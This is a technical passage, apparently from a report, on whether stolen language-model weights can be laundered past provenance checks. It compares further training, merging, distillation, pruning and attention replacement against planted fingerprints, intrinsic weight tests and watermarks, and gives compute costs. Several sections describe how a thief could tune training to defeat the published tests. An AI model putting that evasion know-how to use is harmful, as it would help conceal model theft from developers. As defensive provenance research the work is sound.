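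A thief may be able to use somebody else's further training by merging, which combines the weights of two models with the same architecture and costs almost nothing. The ForgetMark paper tested merges of marked versions of Mistral-7B with Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. With equal weight on both models, one merging method removed the Chain & Hash fingerprint completely but left seven of the eight Instructional Fingerprinting answers. With 30% of the weight on the marked model, those seven were gone too, while ForgetMark's fingerprint still scored 89%. A second method left five of the eight Instructional Fingerprinting answers even with only 10% of the weight on the marked model. But merging works best with a second model from the same base that doesn't carry the mark. Someone who steals an unreleased model is unlikely to have one, unless the theft included an earlier version.

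None of the fine-tuning in these papers was designed to remove a mark. In a 2025 adversarial study, attackers deliberately targeted ten query-only schemes and defeated most of them almost completely.

### Intrinsic marks after hundreds of billions of tokens

Intrinsic marks have survived further training on thousands of times more tokens. The longest run in *Independence Tests for Language Models* is Llemma, a mathematics model that still matched Llama-2-7B after 750 billion further tokens. Its developers started from CodeLlama, a programming model that Meta had built from Llama-2-7B. The 750 billion tokens cover both stages and equal 37.5% of Llama 2's original training.

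By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this further training took 3.2 × 10²² FLOP. At the prices used earlier, it would cost about $38,000 to $176,000. The same share of the $78 million reported for GPT-4 would be about $29 million. A thief with a tenth of the developer's chips would need almost four times as long as the original run.

A rough calculation shows why the weights keep their match for so long. Each hidden unit in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 incoming weights in the part that the test compares. Cosine similarity measures whether two such lists point in the same direction, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Two random lists of this length typically differ from zero by about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016, and the best accidental match among the layer's 11,000 or so units would be about 0.06. Now suppose that further training added random changes ten times as large as the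 original weights. Each unit's similarity to its ancestor would fall to

1/√(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.1,

which is still higher than its similarity to any stranger. Real weights aren't random lists, so accidental matches can be closer than this. But the test needs each unit to resemble its own ancestor only slightly more than it resembles the others, and it doesn't need every unit to do so.

How long a mark lasts also depends on the test. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) look only for traces of the random starting weights. They found that a model favours some tokens over others before any training. When they gave 10,000 random texts to an untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters, it chose the same next token for 10.2% of them. By chance, each token in its vocabulary of about 50,000 would be chosen 0.002% of the time. A model that differed only in its random start favoured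 another token. This happens because the model's hidden layers treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes all inputs towards a shared direction determined by the random starting weights. The attention layers, which average information over the text, then strengthen this effect.

The SeedPrint test gives the same random inputs to two models and finds the positions in the last hidden layer that have the highest average values in both. It then checks whether the values in these positions rise and fall together from one input to the next, and counts a p-value below 0.01 as a match. Four small models still matched their untrained versions after training on about 10 billion tokens of web text, with p-values below 0.003.

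Li and colleagues also tested five descendants of Llama-2-7B, each further trained on between 5 million and 500 billion tokens. The table combines their results with those of the Stanford team and, for comparison, the planted marks that the KinGuard researchers tested on the same base model. In their text, Li and colleagues identify the fourth descendant as Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, with 13 billion tokens, but their results table lists Meditron-7B, a medical model, with 48 billion.

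| Further training of Llama-2-7B | Tokens | Share of original tokens | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, two epochs (*KinGuard*) | at most 106 million | at most 0.005% | Instructional Fingerprinting and Chain & Hash gone; KinGuard's mark at 69% |
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million | 0.00025% | SeedPrint match, p = 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.02% | SeedPrint match, p = 10⁻⁹⁶; Stanford tests match, p < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
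| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.09% | SeedPrint match, p = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B or Meditron-7B | 13 or 48 billion | 0.7% or 2.4% | SeedPrint match, p = 0.0005 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 25% | SeedPrint match, p = 0.002; Stanford tests match, p < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | 750 billion | 37.5% | Stanford tests match, p < 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

SeedPrint detected all five of its descendants, but 500 billion tokens of further training nearly hid CodeLlama from it. CodeLlama's p-value was 0.002, which about one in 500 unrelated models would reach by chance. The extra training had no visible effect on the Stanford tests, which found overwhelming evidence in the same model. They compare finished weights, which also carry what Llama 2 learned in its first 2 trillion tokens, whereas SeedPrint relies on a faint bias left over from before that training.

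HuRef, an older method that measures the similarity of weights directly, failed to identify CodeLlama as a descendant on two scores. Both scores were above 0.98 for the four less heavily trained descendants, but they fell to 0.69 and 0.34 for CodeLlama, and Li and colleagues count both as misses. However, a trace can remain even when the raw score is low. Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between two models' weights as unreliable because some related pairs were further apart than unrelated ones. The Stanford team used shuffled copies to turn that same distance into a reliable test.

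The subject of the new training may matter as much as its length. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues started with a model trained on web text and trained it further, once on children's stories and once on program code. SeedPrint identified the descendant both times. Four older tests, including the two from HuRef, missed the descendant trained on code. One of the four compares how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and critics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model relied on it in a public dispute in 2025. This test also gave a score of 0.95 to an unrelated model trained on the stories, which Li and colleagues count as a false match. That is slightly higher than the 0.948 it gave to CodeLlama, a real descendant of Llama 2. The models in this experiment were small, and the older tests might do better on large ones.

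Methods based on singular values provide broader but less exact evidence. A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are these amounts. Reordering the hidden units does not change them. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) combines the singular values of each weight matrix into one measure of its overall size, then compares how this measure changes across the layers of two models. Among more than 110 pairs of open models, those with a shared base scored highest, those from the same series but of different sizes came next, and those with separate origins scored lowest.

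Three older methods that Chen and colleagues tested also gave high scores to models with a shared base, so all four methods still detected the connection after the post-training that companies normally do. One of the older methods, AWM (2025), matches up the layers of two models and compares their attention weights. But the new score also rises when two models share only a design and a training recipe, as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B do, so a moderately high score doesn't prove that one developer copied another's weights. Chen and colleagues sort the pairs by ancestry, not by the amount of further training, so their results don't show how quickly the trace fades. Two related methods, GhostSpec and SELF, use singular values for the narrower task of comparing a suspect with one named source.

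None of these experiments found the point at which intrinsic marks vanish. Individual scores failed after further training equal to 25% of the original or, in small models, after a switch to code. The Stanford tests detected every descendant in the table, including the one trained longest, whose further training equaled 37.5% of the original. The test of training order described earlier weakened but still worked after 2.3 trillion further tokens, although the original developer had done that training. We can't extrapolate from these results, because a p-value that stays at the smallest value the computer can represent doesn't show how much of the mark has gone.

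### Ordinary training and a determined thief

The developers of CodeLlama and Llemma wanted models that were better at programming and mathematics, and had no reason to care whether they still resembled Llama 2. Ordinary training changes the weights only as far as the new text requires. Developers also tend to keep the changes small, because large ones can destroy what the model has already learned. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that updates from reinforcement learning mostly fall outside a weight matrix's main directions. Several fingerprint tests measure those directions, so it is unsurprising that the tests still work afterwards.

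A thief could use the published tests to find which data and settings weaken the match fastest, and stop training when the match is gone. Llemma's 37.5% shows that a large amount of training doesn't remove the mark by accident, but it doesn't set a minimum for deliberate removal, which might take less. Reordering the hidden units already defeats the exact Stanford test, and the researchers described the layer-replacing adversary that failed against their robust test as only somewhat strong.

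The sample is also biased because people publish models that work, so a run that erased the fingerprint and ruined the model would rarely appear in it. The three Pythia derivatives that evaded the test of training order had all become much worse at predicting text. That suggests a trade-off between hiding a model's origin and keeping its abilities, but three models are too few to show how much ability a thief would lose when trying to do both.

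CodeLlama shows how a later test could expose a thief. Suppose someone had stolen Llama-2-7B, turned it into CodeLlama and checked the result with HuRef, a 2024 method. The scores would have looked reassuring, but the Stanford tests, published a year later, would have exposed the copy immediately. To guard against better tests, a thief who publishes the weights would have to train well past the point at which the known tests fail, with no way to calculate how far.

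### What the thief gets back

Money spent on further training also buys capability. A thief who wants a programming or mathematics model would have to pay for much of this training even if nobody were looking for fingerprints. Only the rest counts as a cost of laundering. If s is the share of the original compute that the further training takes, and v is the fraction of it the thief would have bought anyway, the net laundering share is

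s × (1 − v).

For training on Llemma's scale, s is 37.5%. If two thirds of it served the thief's own purposes, the net share would be 12.5%.

The value of v is probably lower for a frontier model. Llama 2 had plenty to learn about code and mathematics, but a frontier developer will already have trained its model heavily on both. The thief's data may also be worse than the developer's, in which case the extra tokens add little or even undo some of the post-training. The thief gains most from data the developer lacked, such as text in the thief's own language or records from a specialised industry.

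For planted marks, v can be close to 1. A company that adapts a stolen model to its own customers will fine-tune it anyway, and in the KinGuard tests fine-tuning was enough to erase two of the older marks from Llama-2-7B. The thief would then have removed the mark at no extra cost, possibly without knowing it was there. Developers can respond by planting more questions, but this can reduce the model's quality. In the ForgetMark tests, average accuracy on 18 standard tests fell from 63.1% to 59.3% when the set doubled from 100 questions to 200. Intrinsic marks can survive training that is useful to the thief. The whole training budget for Llemma bought mathematical capability, but the training did not hide where the model came from.

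## Distillation into a new network: compute, data and lost capability

Even the longest published run of further training left weights that obviously matched the original's. Distilling the stolen model into a student that starts from random weights avoids this, because the student's weights are not derived from the stolen ones. But the thief has to pay for a second training run and loses any capability the student fails to learn.

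### What a student can learn from a teacher

A thief who holds the weights can use the teacher's probabilities for every next token, while someone who buys access through a public interface usually gets only the text. If the teacher continues "She poured herself a cup of" with "tea", the text shows that "tea" was possible, but the probabilities also show that "coffee" was nearly as likely and "gravel" was much less likely.

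To learn from the full probabilities, the student minimises

loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where the sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary, p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. Ordinary pretraining uses the same formula, but p is then 1 for the token that came next in the text and 0 for all the others. A student that trains on text written by the teacher is also in this position. It has to work out the teacher's preferences from many examples of single choices.

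*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Apple researchers, tested how much this extra information matters. Students that learned from the full probabilities were well calibrated, meaning their confidence matched how often they were right. Students that saw only the teacher's most likely token became overconfident, and longer training made this worse. Text sampled from the teacher is less misleading, because unlikely tokens appear about as often as the teacher's probabilities imply, but the student needs a lot of it. Cutting off the teacher's less likely tokens also produced worse students, unless they trained on the real next tokens as well.

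The models in the study had a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens. At two bytes per probability, storing the teacher's full probabilities for 100 billion tokens of text would take about 6.4 petabytes. A thief would therefore usually run the teacher alongside the student and discard the probabilities after use, which means paying to run the teacher again for each new attempt.

### The bill for the teacher and the student

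Running the model accounts for two of the six operations per parameter that training needs for each token. Busbridge and colleagues use this to split the cost of distillation into two parts. In the simple form used here so far, it is

C ≈ 6 × N_S × D + 2 × N_T × D,

where N_S and N_T are the parameters of the student and teacher, and D is the number of tokens they both read. Dividing by the teacher's own training compute gives the laundering share:

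share = (D / D_T) × (N_S / N_T + 1/3),

where D_T is the number of tokens the teacher trained on.

If the student is as large as the teacher, running the teacher takes a quarter of the compute. If the student is a third of the teacher's size, running the teacher and training the student take equal compute, and below that size the teacher takes most of it. Shrinking the student therefore saves less and less. Even with a tiny student, distillation would take a fraction of the original training compute equal to a third of D / D_T, or 5% if the student read 15% as many tokens as the teacher had.

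If the student learns from text alone, the teacher has to generate that text. Generating a token takes about as many operations as processing one in existing text, but the teacher must generate tokens one after another, which usually uses chips less efficiently. The thief can store the text cheaply, though, and train several students on it.

Distillation also needs unlabeled data to run through both models. Ordinary web text is enough to transfer general knowledge of language, but it brings out little of what the developer added in post-training, since web pages contain few of the requests that an assistant receives. To copy those additions, the thief needs a broad collection of prompts, because the student will learn only the behavior that the prompts bring out.

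### The 60 to 80% figure

The best-known estimate of what it takes to rebuild a model at full size comes from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), in which Lee, Foote and colleagues tried to remove a capability so thoroughly that brief retraining would not restore it. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and then trained them to suppress their Korean. They damaged a copy of each model by shrinking its weights and adding random noise, then repaired the copy by distilling the undamaged version into it. They stopped when the copy reached at least 95% of the undamaged version's performance on English, or when it had been trained on all the pretraining data once.

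A second experiment removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract. At the strongest settings, the repaired models were as resistant to relearning as models retrained without the unwanted data, and producing them took 60 to 80% as much compute.

Lee and colleagues count compute in training steps, but a distillation step also has to run the teacher, so this percentage isn't a laundering share. If every step covered the same number of tokens, including the teacher would raise the range by a third, to between 80 and 107%. In the language experiment, however, the retrained model read only the billion English tokens, half of what the original had read, so the range there would be about 40 to 53% of the original's training compute.

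The student was not a new network either. At the highest noise setting, it started from the old weights at a fifth of their size, plus noise at 8% of the usual starting size. If the trained weights were about as large as fresh random ones, the cosine similarity between the student's starting point and the original would be

0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.08²) ≈ 0.93.

By the rough calculation for Llama-2-7B, a similarity of 0.1 is enough to match a hidden unit with its ancestor. Distillation then moves the weights further, and the researchers had no reason to test for common origin afterwards. But a thief who paid 60 to 80% for this kind of student should still expect the weight tests to reveal its origin.

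One of the paper's authors has since warned against treating the percentage as a hard number, and considers it more useful for comparing different amounts of noise. In the same experiments, distilling into a fresh network took about as much compute as retraining, which the author also found surprising. The author suggested that the team might have needed a different temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the teacher's probabilities), or that the original models might have trained too briefly.

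The Apple study counts against the temperature explanation, because its students did best with the probabilities unchanged. The other explanation fits the numbers better, since the 100-million-parameter models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter and Llama-2-7B on nearly 300. If a student needs roughly the same amount of text in both cases, distillation takes a much smaller share of the original compute when the original training was long.

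Lee and colleagues removed weapons-related knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, by shrinking each of its weights by a quarter and distilling on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. The resulting model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, which they attribute to the short training. A student that starts with none of the original weights has far more to recover than this model, which kept three quarters of each one.

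### How cost and capability fall with size

Busbridge and colleagues provide a better basis for estimating the cost of a fresh network. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and fitted formulas to 73 ordinary training runs and 697 distillations. The formulas predict a model's loss on new text, usually to within about 1%. For a model trained from scratch with N parameters on D tokens,

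L = 1.22 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452.

For a student of the same size that reads the same amount of text,

L_S = L_T + g × (2243 / N^0.321 + 24181 / D^0.637)^0.764,

where L_T is the teacher's loss. The factor g lies between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as the student becomes a stronger learner compared with the teacher. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T.

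Suppose the thief has stolen the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its loss is about 1.89 according to the formula for ordinary training, though this is an extrapolation because the experiments stopped at 512 billion tokens. The thief distils it into students of three sizes, using 100 billion tokens for each. The last column gives the compute that somebody without the stolen model would need to train a model with the same size and loss as each student, as a percentage of the stolen model's training compute.

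| Student's parameters | Laundering share | Student's loss | Loss from scratch on the same text | Compute to match the student from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 6.7% | 2.00 | 2.04 | 9.2% |
| 3 billion | 3.8% | 2.07 | 2.12 | 4.3% |
| 1 billion | 2.4% | 2.21 | 2.24 | 1.3% |

Distillation preserves little of the stolen model's capability, as the last column shows, so the low figures in the second column are misleading. The full-size student is only as good as a model trained from scratch with less than a tenth of the original compute, and having the stolen teacher saves the thief about a quarter of that compute. The smallest student takes nearly twice as much compute as training an equally good model from scratch, because the thief has to run a teacher seven times the student's size on every token.

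Spending more does not widen the gap. Training the full-size student on 500 billion tokens raises the laundering share to 33% and lowers the loss to about 1.94, but a model trained from scratch on the same text reaches the same loss without a teacher. This matches the paper's general finding that ordinary training always catches up with distillation given enough data or compute. Distillation is more efficient only below a certain budget, which grows with student size, and only if the teacher already exists or has other uses.

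These figures are rough. An error of 1% in the predicted loss would change the matching amount of text by a third or more, so the saving on the full-size student could be close to nothing or about twice as large. The paper reports larger savings in two cases. A student with 500 million parameters and a loss of 2.4 took about three quarters of the compute of ordinary training, and one with 10 billion parameters and a loss of 2.2 took about half. The paper gives both figures for a scenario in which the teacher has to be trained first, but they probably belong to one in which the teacher already exists, because the paper reports elsewhere that training the teacher first always takes more compute than ordinary training.

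In the experiments, improving the teacher eventually made students worse, an effect called the capacity gap. By the formula, for example, the 1-billion-parameter student would reach the same loss of about 2.2 with a weaker teacher whose own loss was 2.0. A thief who wants a small student therefore gains nothing from the last and most expensive part of the stolen model's training, at least by this measure.

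The measure leaves out much of what makes a frontier model worth stealing. Teachers and students in the study were trained on different parts of the same public dataset, so the teachers had no better data to pass on. A frontier developer's data is often better than anything the thief can obtain, and some of that advantage should reach the student through the teacher's probabilities. The models also had no post-training. Their scores on simple language tests followed the loss closely, but most of them did little better than chance on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so we can't use the formulas to predict how much reasoning ability a student would keep.

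AI companies evidently find distillation worthwhile for making smaller models. According to Busbridge and colleagues, it produced more capable models than ordinary pretraining in Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM families, though another study found the opposite. These companies accept a weaker student because it is cheaper to run, and they already own the teacher. They have not reported how they accounted for total compute when choosing the teacher's size, so their results don't show what a thief would pay to keep most of a large model's ability.

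### Skills gained by reinforcement learning

A model trained by reinforcement learning has to attempt many problems, and often the only feedback is whether each final answer was right. A student model trained to copy its finished solutions gets feedback on every token and skips the failed attempts. In principle, distillation should therefore transfer skills learned through reinforcement learning with much less compute than it took to develop them.

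The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. Its developer trained smaller models on text R1 had written, and Busbridge and colleagues cite these models among the successes of distillation. But they did not study distillation from text and say they can't be sure their formulas apply to it.

A thief could do this kind of distillation by training an existing open model, instead of a new network, on the stolen model's solutions. If both models had 7 billion parameters and the solutions came to a billion tokens, generating them and training on them once would take 5.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 0.07% of the compute in the 7-billion-parameter example. The student would be independent of the stolen model but would carry the open model's fingerprints. Its general knowledge would also come from the open model, so this method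 would copy only selected skills from the stolen one.

The thief needs problems that exercise the skills the teacher gained through reinforcement learning, and a student that has seen only correct solutions may not learn how the teacher recovers from mistakes. Neither study of distillation costs measured how much of these skills survives distillation, so the loss for frontier models is unknown. It could well be smaller than the loss in general knowledge, because a set of worked solutions is much smaller than a pretraining dataset.

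### Planted questions in a new network

Most planted marks depend on secret questions, and a student learns the planted answer only if the distillation text contains the question or something close to it. The 16-token keys of Nasery and colleagues are very unlikely to appear there by chance. Marks spread over many ordinary questions, as in SimPrint, are more likely to pass to the student because the thief's text may cover the same subjects.

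The unlearning experiments provide some indirect evidence. Lee and colleagues distilled models whose knowledge of Korean was hidden into students with fresh weights, using the same unlabelled text as in pretraining. The students learned Korean far more slowly than their teachers relearned it, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen it. An ability that a teacher keeps in its weights but does not show in its outputs therefore mostly does not pass to the student, and a planted answer is hidden in the same way if nobody triggers it. However, the researchers did not test fingerprints, and their teachers had been trained to suppress Korean even when it came up.

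### Watermarks that pass through text

A watermark on the teacher's text is more likely to reach the student, because it is present in everything the teacher generates. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green" list containing a fixed fraction of the vocabulary. Each time the model picks a token, the developer's software makes the green ones slightly more likely. A student trained on enough of this text learns a weaker version of the same preference.

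To test a suspect model, the owner gives it n different contexts and measures how often it chooses a green token. If the model has no connection with the key, this rate should be close to the fraction γ of tokens that are green. For an observed rate r above γ,

p = exp(−2 × n × (r − γ)²)

is a safe upper limit on the p-value, according to Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*. If the student chooses green tokens one percentage point more often than expected, the owner needs about 35,000 contexts to reach a p-value of 0.001. With an excess of five points, 1,400 are enough. The test works from the student's answers alone, although having its exact probabilities makes the measurement less noisy.

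The mark must be strong enough for the student to learn without spoiling the teacher's answers. The ordinary scheme boosts all green tokens equally, including some that hardly fit the sentence. Xu and colleagues instead use a stand-in model for the unknown student, and give the largest boost to green tokens to which the stand-in already assigns high probability. They calculated that these tokens shift the student's token probabilities most during training.

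The tests covered school mathematics, conversation and programming. On the mathematics problems, the average p-value fell from 0.09 with the ordinary watermark to 0.01 with the new one, while the teacher was equally accurate with both. The method also worked when the owner didn't know the student's architecture. A p-value of 0.01 is still modest evidence, though more contexts would strengthen it if the student had learned the watermark.

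The guarantee against false accusations assumes that an innocent model is independent of the secret key. A company that trains on web pages may unknowingly include some of the teacher's marked text, and the test could then flag its model even though nobody distilled the teacher on purpose. That risk is small for a stolen model that was never public, since little of its text would be online.

### Why the thief's text is unmarked

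The results on watermarked text matter mostly for customers who distil a model through a public interface. A thief who has the weights can run the teacher with other software and get text and probabilities without any watermark that the provider's software adds. Kuditipudi and colleagues exclude such watermarks from their comparison for that reason. The method in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* has the same weakness, although it was designed to catch distillation.

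A developer can get around this by training the watermark into the weights, so that the model favours green tokens whatever software runs it. An earlier scheme did this only for French text, to limit the damage. The owner asks a suspect model questions in French and counts the green tokens in the answers. If a quarter of tokens are green, 1,000 unmarked tokens should contain about 250 of them, with a standard deviation of 14. A count of 300 or more would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tests.

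Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, found that this protection degrades the model more than its inventors had reported. They repeated the experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and had it write stories in French. Perplexity rose from 4.63 to 28.27, and the average rating from another language model fell from 7.76 to 3.73. The score on the French test that the inventors had used fell only from 64% to 61%, because the test consists largely of questions with fixed answers. The figure that the inventors had reported as perplexity was actually the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

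Halving the watermark's strength still left perplexity at more than twice its normal level. At a quarter of the strength, the mark was no longer reliably detectable after changes such as fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues improved the trade-off by favouring only green tokens that the model already considered almost as likely as its first choice. The mark in each answer need not be strong, because an owner can ask a suspect model many questions and combine the evidence.

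The researchers tested their marks against changes in sampling, reduced numerical precision, pruning and fine-tuning, but not against distillation into a new network. A mark carried by French text would probably pass to a student if the thief's data included French. The preference for green tokens is part of the marked model's probabilities, which the student learns to copy, and the developer itself used distillation to put the mark into the weights. A student that never sees French probably wouldn't acquire the mark. But the thief doesn't know which subject or language carries it, and leaving out many of them would produce a much weaker student.

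The size of this effect is unknown. Exposing a student that copied the preference only partly would take more questions, and Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning often destroys a watermark in the base model. Even so, a mark in the teacher's ordinary output is the most promising evidence against a thief who distils, because it can disappear only if the student does not imitate some of the teacher's behaviour or if later training overwrites the mark.

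### Finding an unmarked teacher from a student's answers

If the developer planted nothing, it can only look for similarities between the two models' answers. But Kuditipudi and colleagues found that similar training data can also produce similar answers. Searching for whole passages the student has memorised is not much better. Xu and colleagues cite surveys in which methods for recognising a model's pretraining text performed close to chance. A model may fail to reproduce passages it was trained on, and it sometimes produces passages that weren't in its training data.

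Subliminal learning, discovered in 2025, seemed to offer something better. A teacher model passes a preference to a student through unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a model that it loved a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept 10,000 answers that contained only numbers, fine-tuned the same model on them without the instruction, and asked it for its favourite animal. In one version, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

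A teacher model can also pass a preference to a student through ordinary prose. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports fine-tuning students on paraphrases written by a teacher with a favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even when the text expressed dislike of it. A developer might hope to recognise a student by such inherited quirks, since filtering the text by its meaning would not remove them.

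The effect is too fragile for that. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the instructions that accompanied the training data. A student told during fine-tuning that it was ChatGPT mentioned wolves in up to 97.9% of its answers when it was later told the same thing, but in 0.9% when it was told it was Qwen. They saw the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It also disappeared when they trained all the weights, as a thief building a new network must, instead of the small added matrices of LoRA.

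The inherited preference isn't specific enough to identify one teacher, either. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that transmitted traits fall into clusters, and that early in training a student picks up traits similar to the teacher's as well as the intended one. Several different teachers could therefore give a student much the same preferences, and a preference for wolves is common enough among unrelated models to be weak evidence that a model was distilled from a stolen one.

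The original work on subliminal learning identified a more basic obstacle. The effect appeared only when teacher and student shared the same base model or had closely matched ones. Two models with a common starting point respond to the same small change in much the same way, so copying the teacher's numbers pulls the student's other behaviour in the same direction. Models with separate random initialisations lack this alignment. A subliminal trace would therefore be most likely in a student that kept some of the stolen weights, and an open-box check could already link those weights to the source.

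## Converting the architecture: cheap changes and the traces they leave

Converting a model's architecture costs far less than training a student network with fresh weights, because the converted model has much less to relearn. Developers often convert their own models, or openly released ones, for ordinary commercial reasons, so researchers have been able to try fingerprint tests on real converted models.

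### Three kinds of conversion

Pruning removes parts of a model, such as whole layers or some of the hidden units within each layer, to make it cheaper to run. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 from a pruned Llama-3.1-8B. Heavy pruning damages a model, so developers usually train it further afterwards. For their SELF tests, Zhang and colleagues pruned Llama-2-7B by deleting rows and columns of its weight matrices. A pruning ratio of 25% raised the model's perplexity on one standard benchmark above 60, which is worse than the best results from LSTMs, an older type of network.

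Attention replacement changes the part of the model that uses information from earlier text. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token stays constant. A company that processes long documents can save a lot of money this way.

Upcycling turns a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a larger mixture-of-experts model. The new model starts from the dense model's weights, and further training makes its experts specialise. Alibaba built Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from a 1.8-billion-parameter model and said it matched a 7-billion-parameter model while using a third as many active parameters.

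### What conversion costs

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention layers in the 7, 32 and 72 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They copied everything else unchanged and started the new layers from the old attention matrices wherever the two designs had corresponding parts. They then used 100 million tokens to train each new layer to reproduce the outputs of the one it replaced. Next, they trained the whole model to match the original's token probabilities, and finally they trained it on longer texts. The process took 350 to 700 million tokens in total, less than 0.005% of what the original models were trained on.

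On eight AMD MI300X chips, converting the 7-billion-parameter model took about 7 hours (roughly 58 chip-hours), and converting the 72-billion-parameter model took about 68 hours (roughly 540 chip-hours). The researchers put the cost of the largest conversion below $2,000. Later work on such methods, such as *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026), may have lowered the price.

To measure how much ability survived, Goldstein and colleagues used a relative score,

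(s − r) / (t − r),

where s is the converted model's accuracy, t the original's and r the accuracy of random guessing. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 92% on MMLU. If the original answered 75% of the four-choice questions correctly, that would mean about 71% for the converted model. It scored 98% on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and an average of 101% on five easier tests of common sense and school science.

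These scores somewhat overstate how well the conversion works. The converted models did less well on complex tasks with long texts, since a summary of fixed size can't hold everything. When the researchers converted Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, the converted model gained less from longer reasoning than the original. It also fell into repetitive loops until the researchers added worked reasoning examples to the training data. Conversion would therefore make a stolen frontier model less useful to a thief who wanted it for long reasoning.

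Training on more tokens doesn't reliably preserve more ability. Goldstein and colleagues compared several earlier conversions. One used 100 billion tokens and kept only 22% of the MMLU score, while another used 8 to 12 billion and kept 84%. One that used 40 million did worse than random guessing. The researchers credit their own result to the attention design, data and training settings they found by trial and error. A thief with a similar model could follow the published recipe, but an unusual architecture might require a new round of trial and error.

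Converting the 7-billion-parameter example with 700 million tokens would have a laundering share of just under 0.05%, including running the original model. The same share of GPT-4's reported $78 million would be about $39,000.

The cost of pruning or upcycling depends mainly on the training that follows. If the thief trains the converted model on ordinary text, without running the original alongside it, the laundering share is the ratio of additional to original training tokens, multiplied by the ratio of the converted model's active parameters to the original's. Pruning the 7-billion-parameter example to 3 billion and training it on 100 billion tokens gives a share of 2.1%. Upcycling the same example to 14 billion active parameters and training on the same text gives 10%. These token budgets are only illustrations. Much of an upcycled model's training goes toward improving it, so a thief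 who only wanted a different structure might stop earlier.

### What the checks found in converted models

Weight comparisons have to allow for parts that are missing, duplicated or a different size. The robust test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* can do this, using the hidden units in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time. SELF calculates a distance between two models from singular values and related quantities in the attention matrices of their first eight layers. Zhang and colleagues treat a distance below 24 as evidence of derivation. The unrelated models they compared with Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all had distances above 34.

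*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) presents a third test, MDIR. Goldstein was also the lead author on *RADLADS*. MDIR starts with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model. It calculates the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. For models with a common origin, this rotation changes almost nothing or only reorders the numbers. For models with separate origins, it should be random.

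| Converted model | Source | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned | Stanford test matched all 28 layers |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned | Stanford test matched 13 of 16 layers; MDIR matched all 16 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned | Stanford test matched all 16 layers |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7B | Llama-2-7B | Pruned | Stanford test matched all 32 layers; SELF distance 9.8 |
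| Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B | Llama-2-7B | Pruned | Stanford test matched 23 of 24 layers; SELF distance 16.8 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | Mistral-7B | Layers duplicated | MDIR traced the copied layers |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Upcycled | MDIR match |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | Qwen2-7B | Upcycled | MDIR match |
| RWKV-7-World-2.9B | RWKV-6-Finch-3B | New linear-attention design | MDIR match |
| StripedHyena-Nous-7B | Mistral-7B | Mixed architecture | Stanford test matched some components |

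The tests often showed how the developer had made the conversion. Llama-3.2-3B has counterparts of every layer of Llama-3.1-8B except 11, 17, 23 and 29. Meta had also cut the hidden units in each layer from 14,336 to 8,192, and the units it kept in the first layer came from throughout the original list. The Stanford researchers counted a p-value below 0.0001 as a match. Across 32 × 28 = 896 pairs of layers, that threshold would produce about 0.09 false matches by chance, so chance can't explain 28 matches in the right order.

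For Llama-3.2-1B, the Stanford test missed three layers, but the 13 it identified match MDIR's list exactly. The agreement is useful evidence because the two tests used different weights. MDIR also found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral-7B followed by its last 24, as SOLAR's developers had stated.

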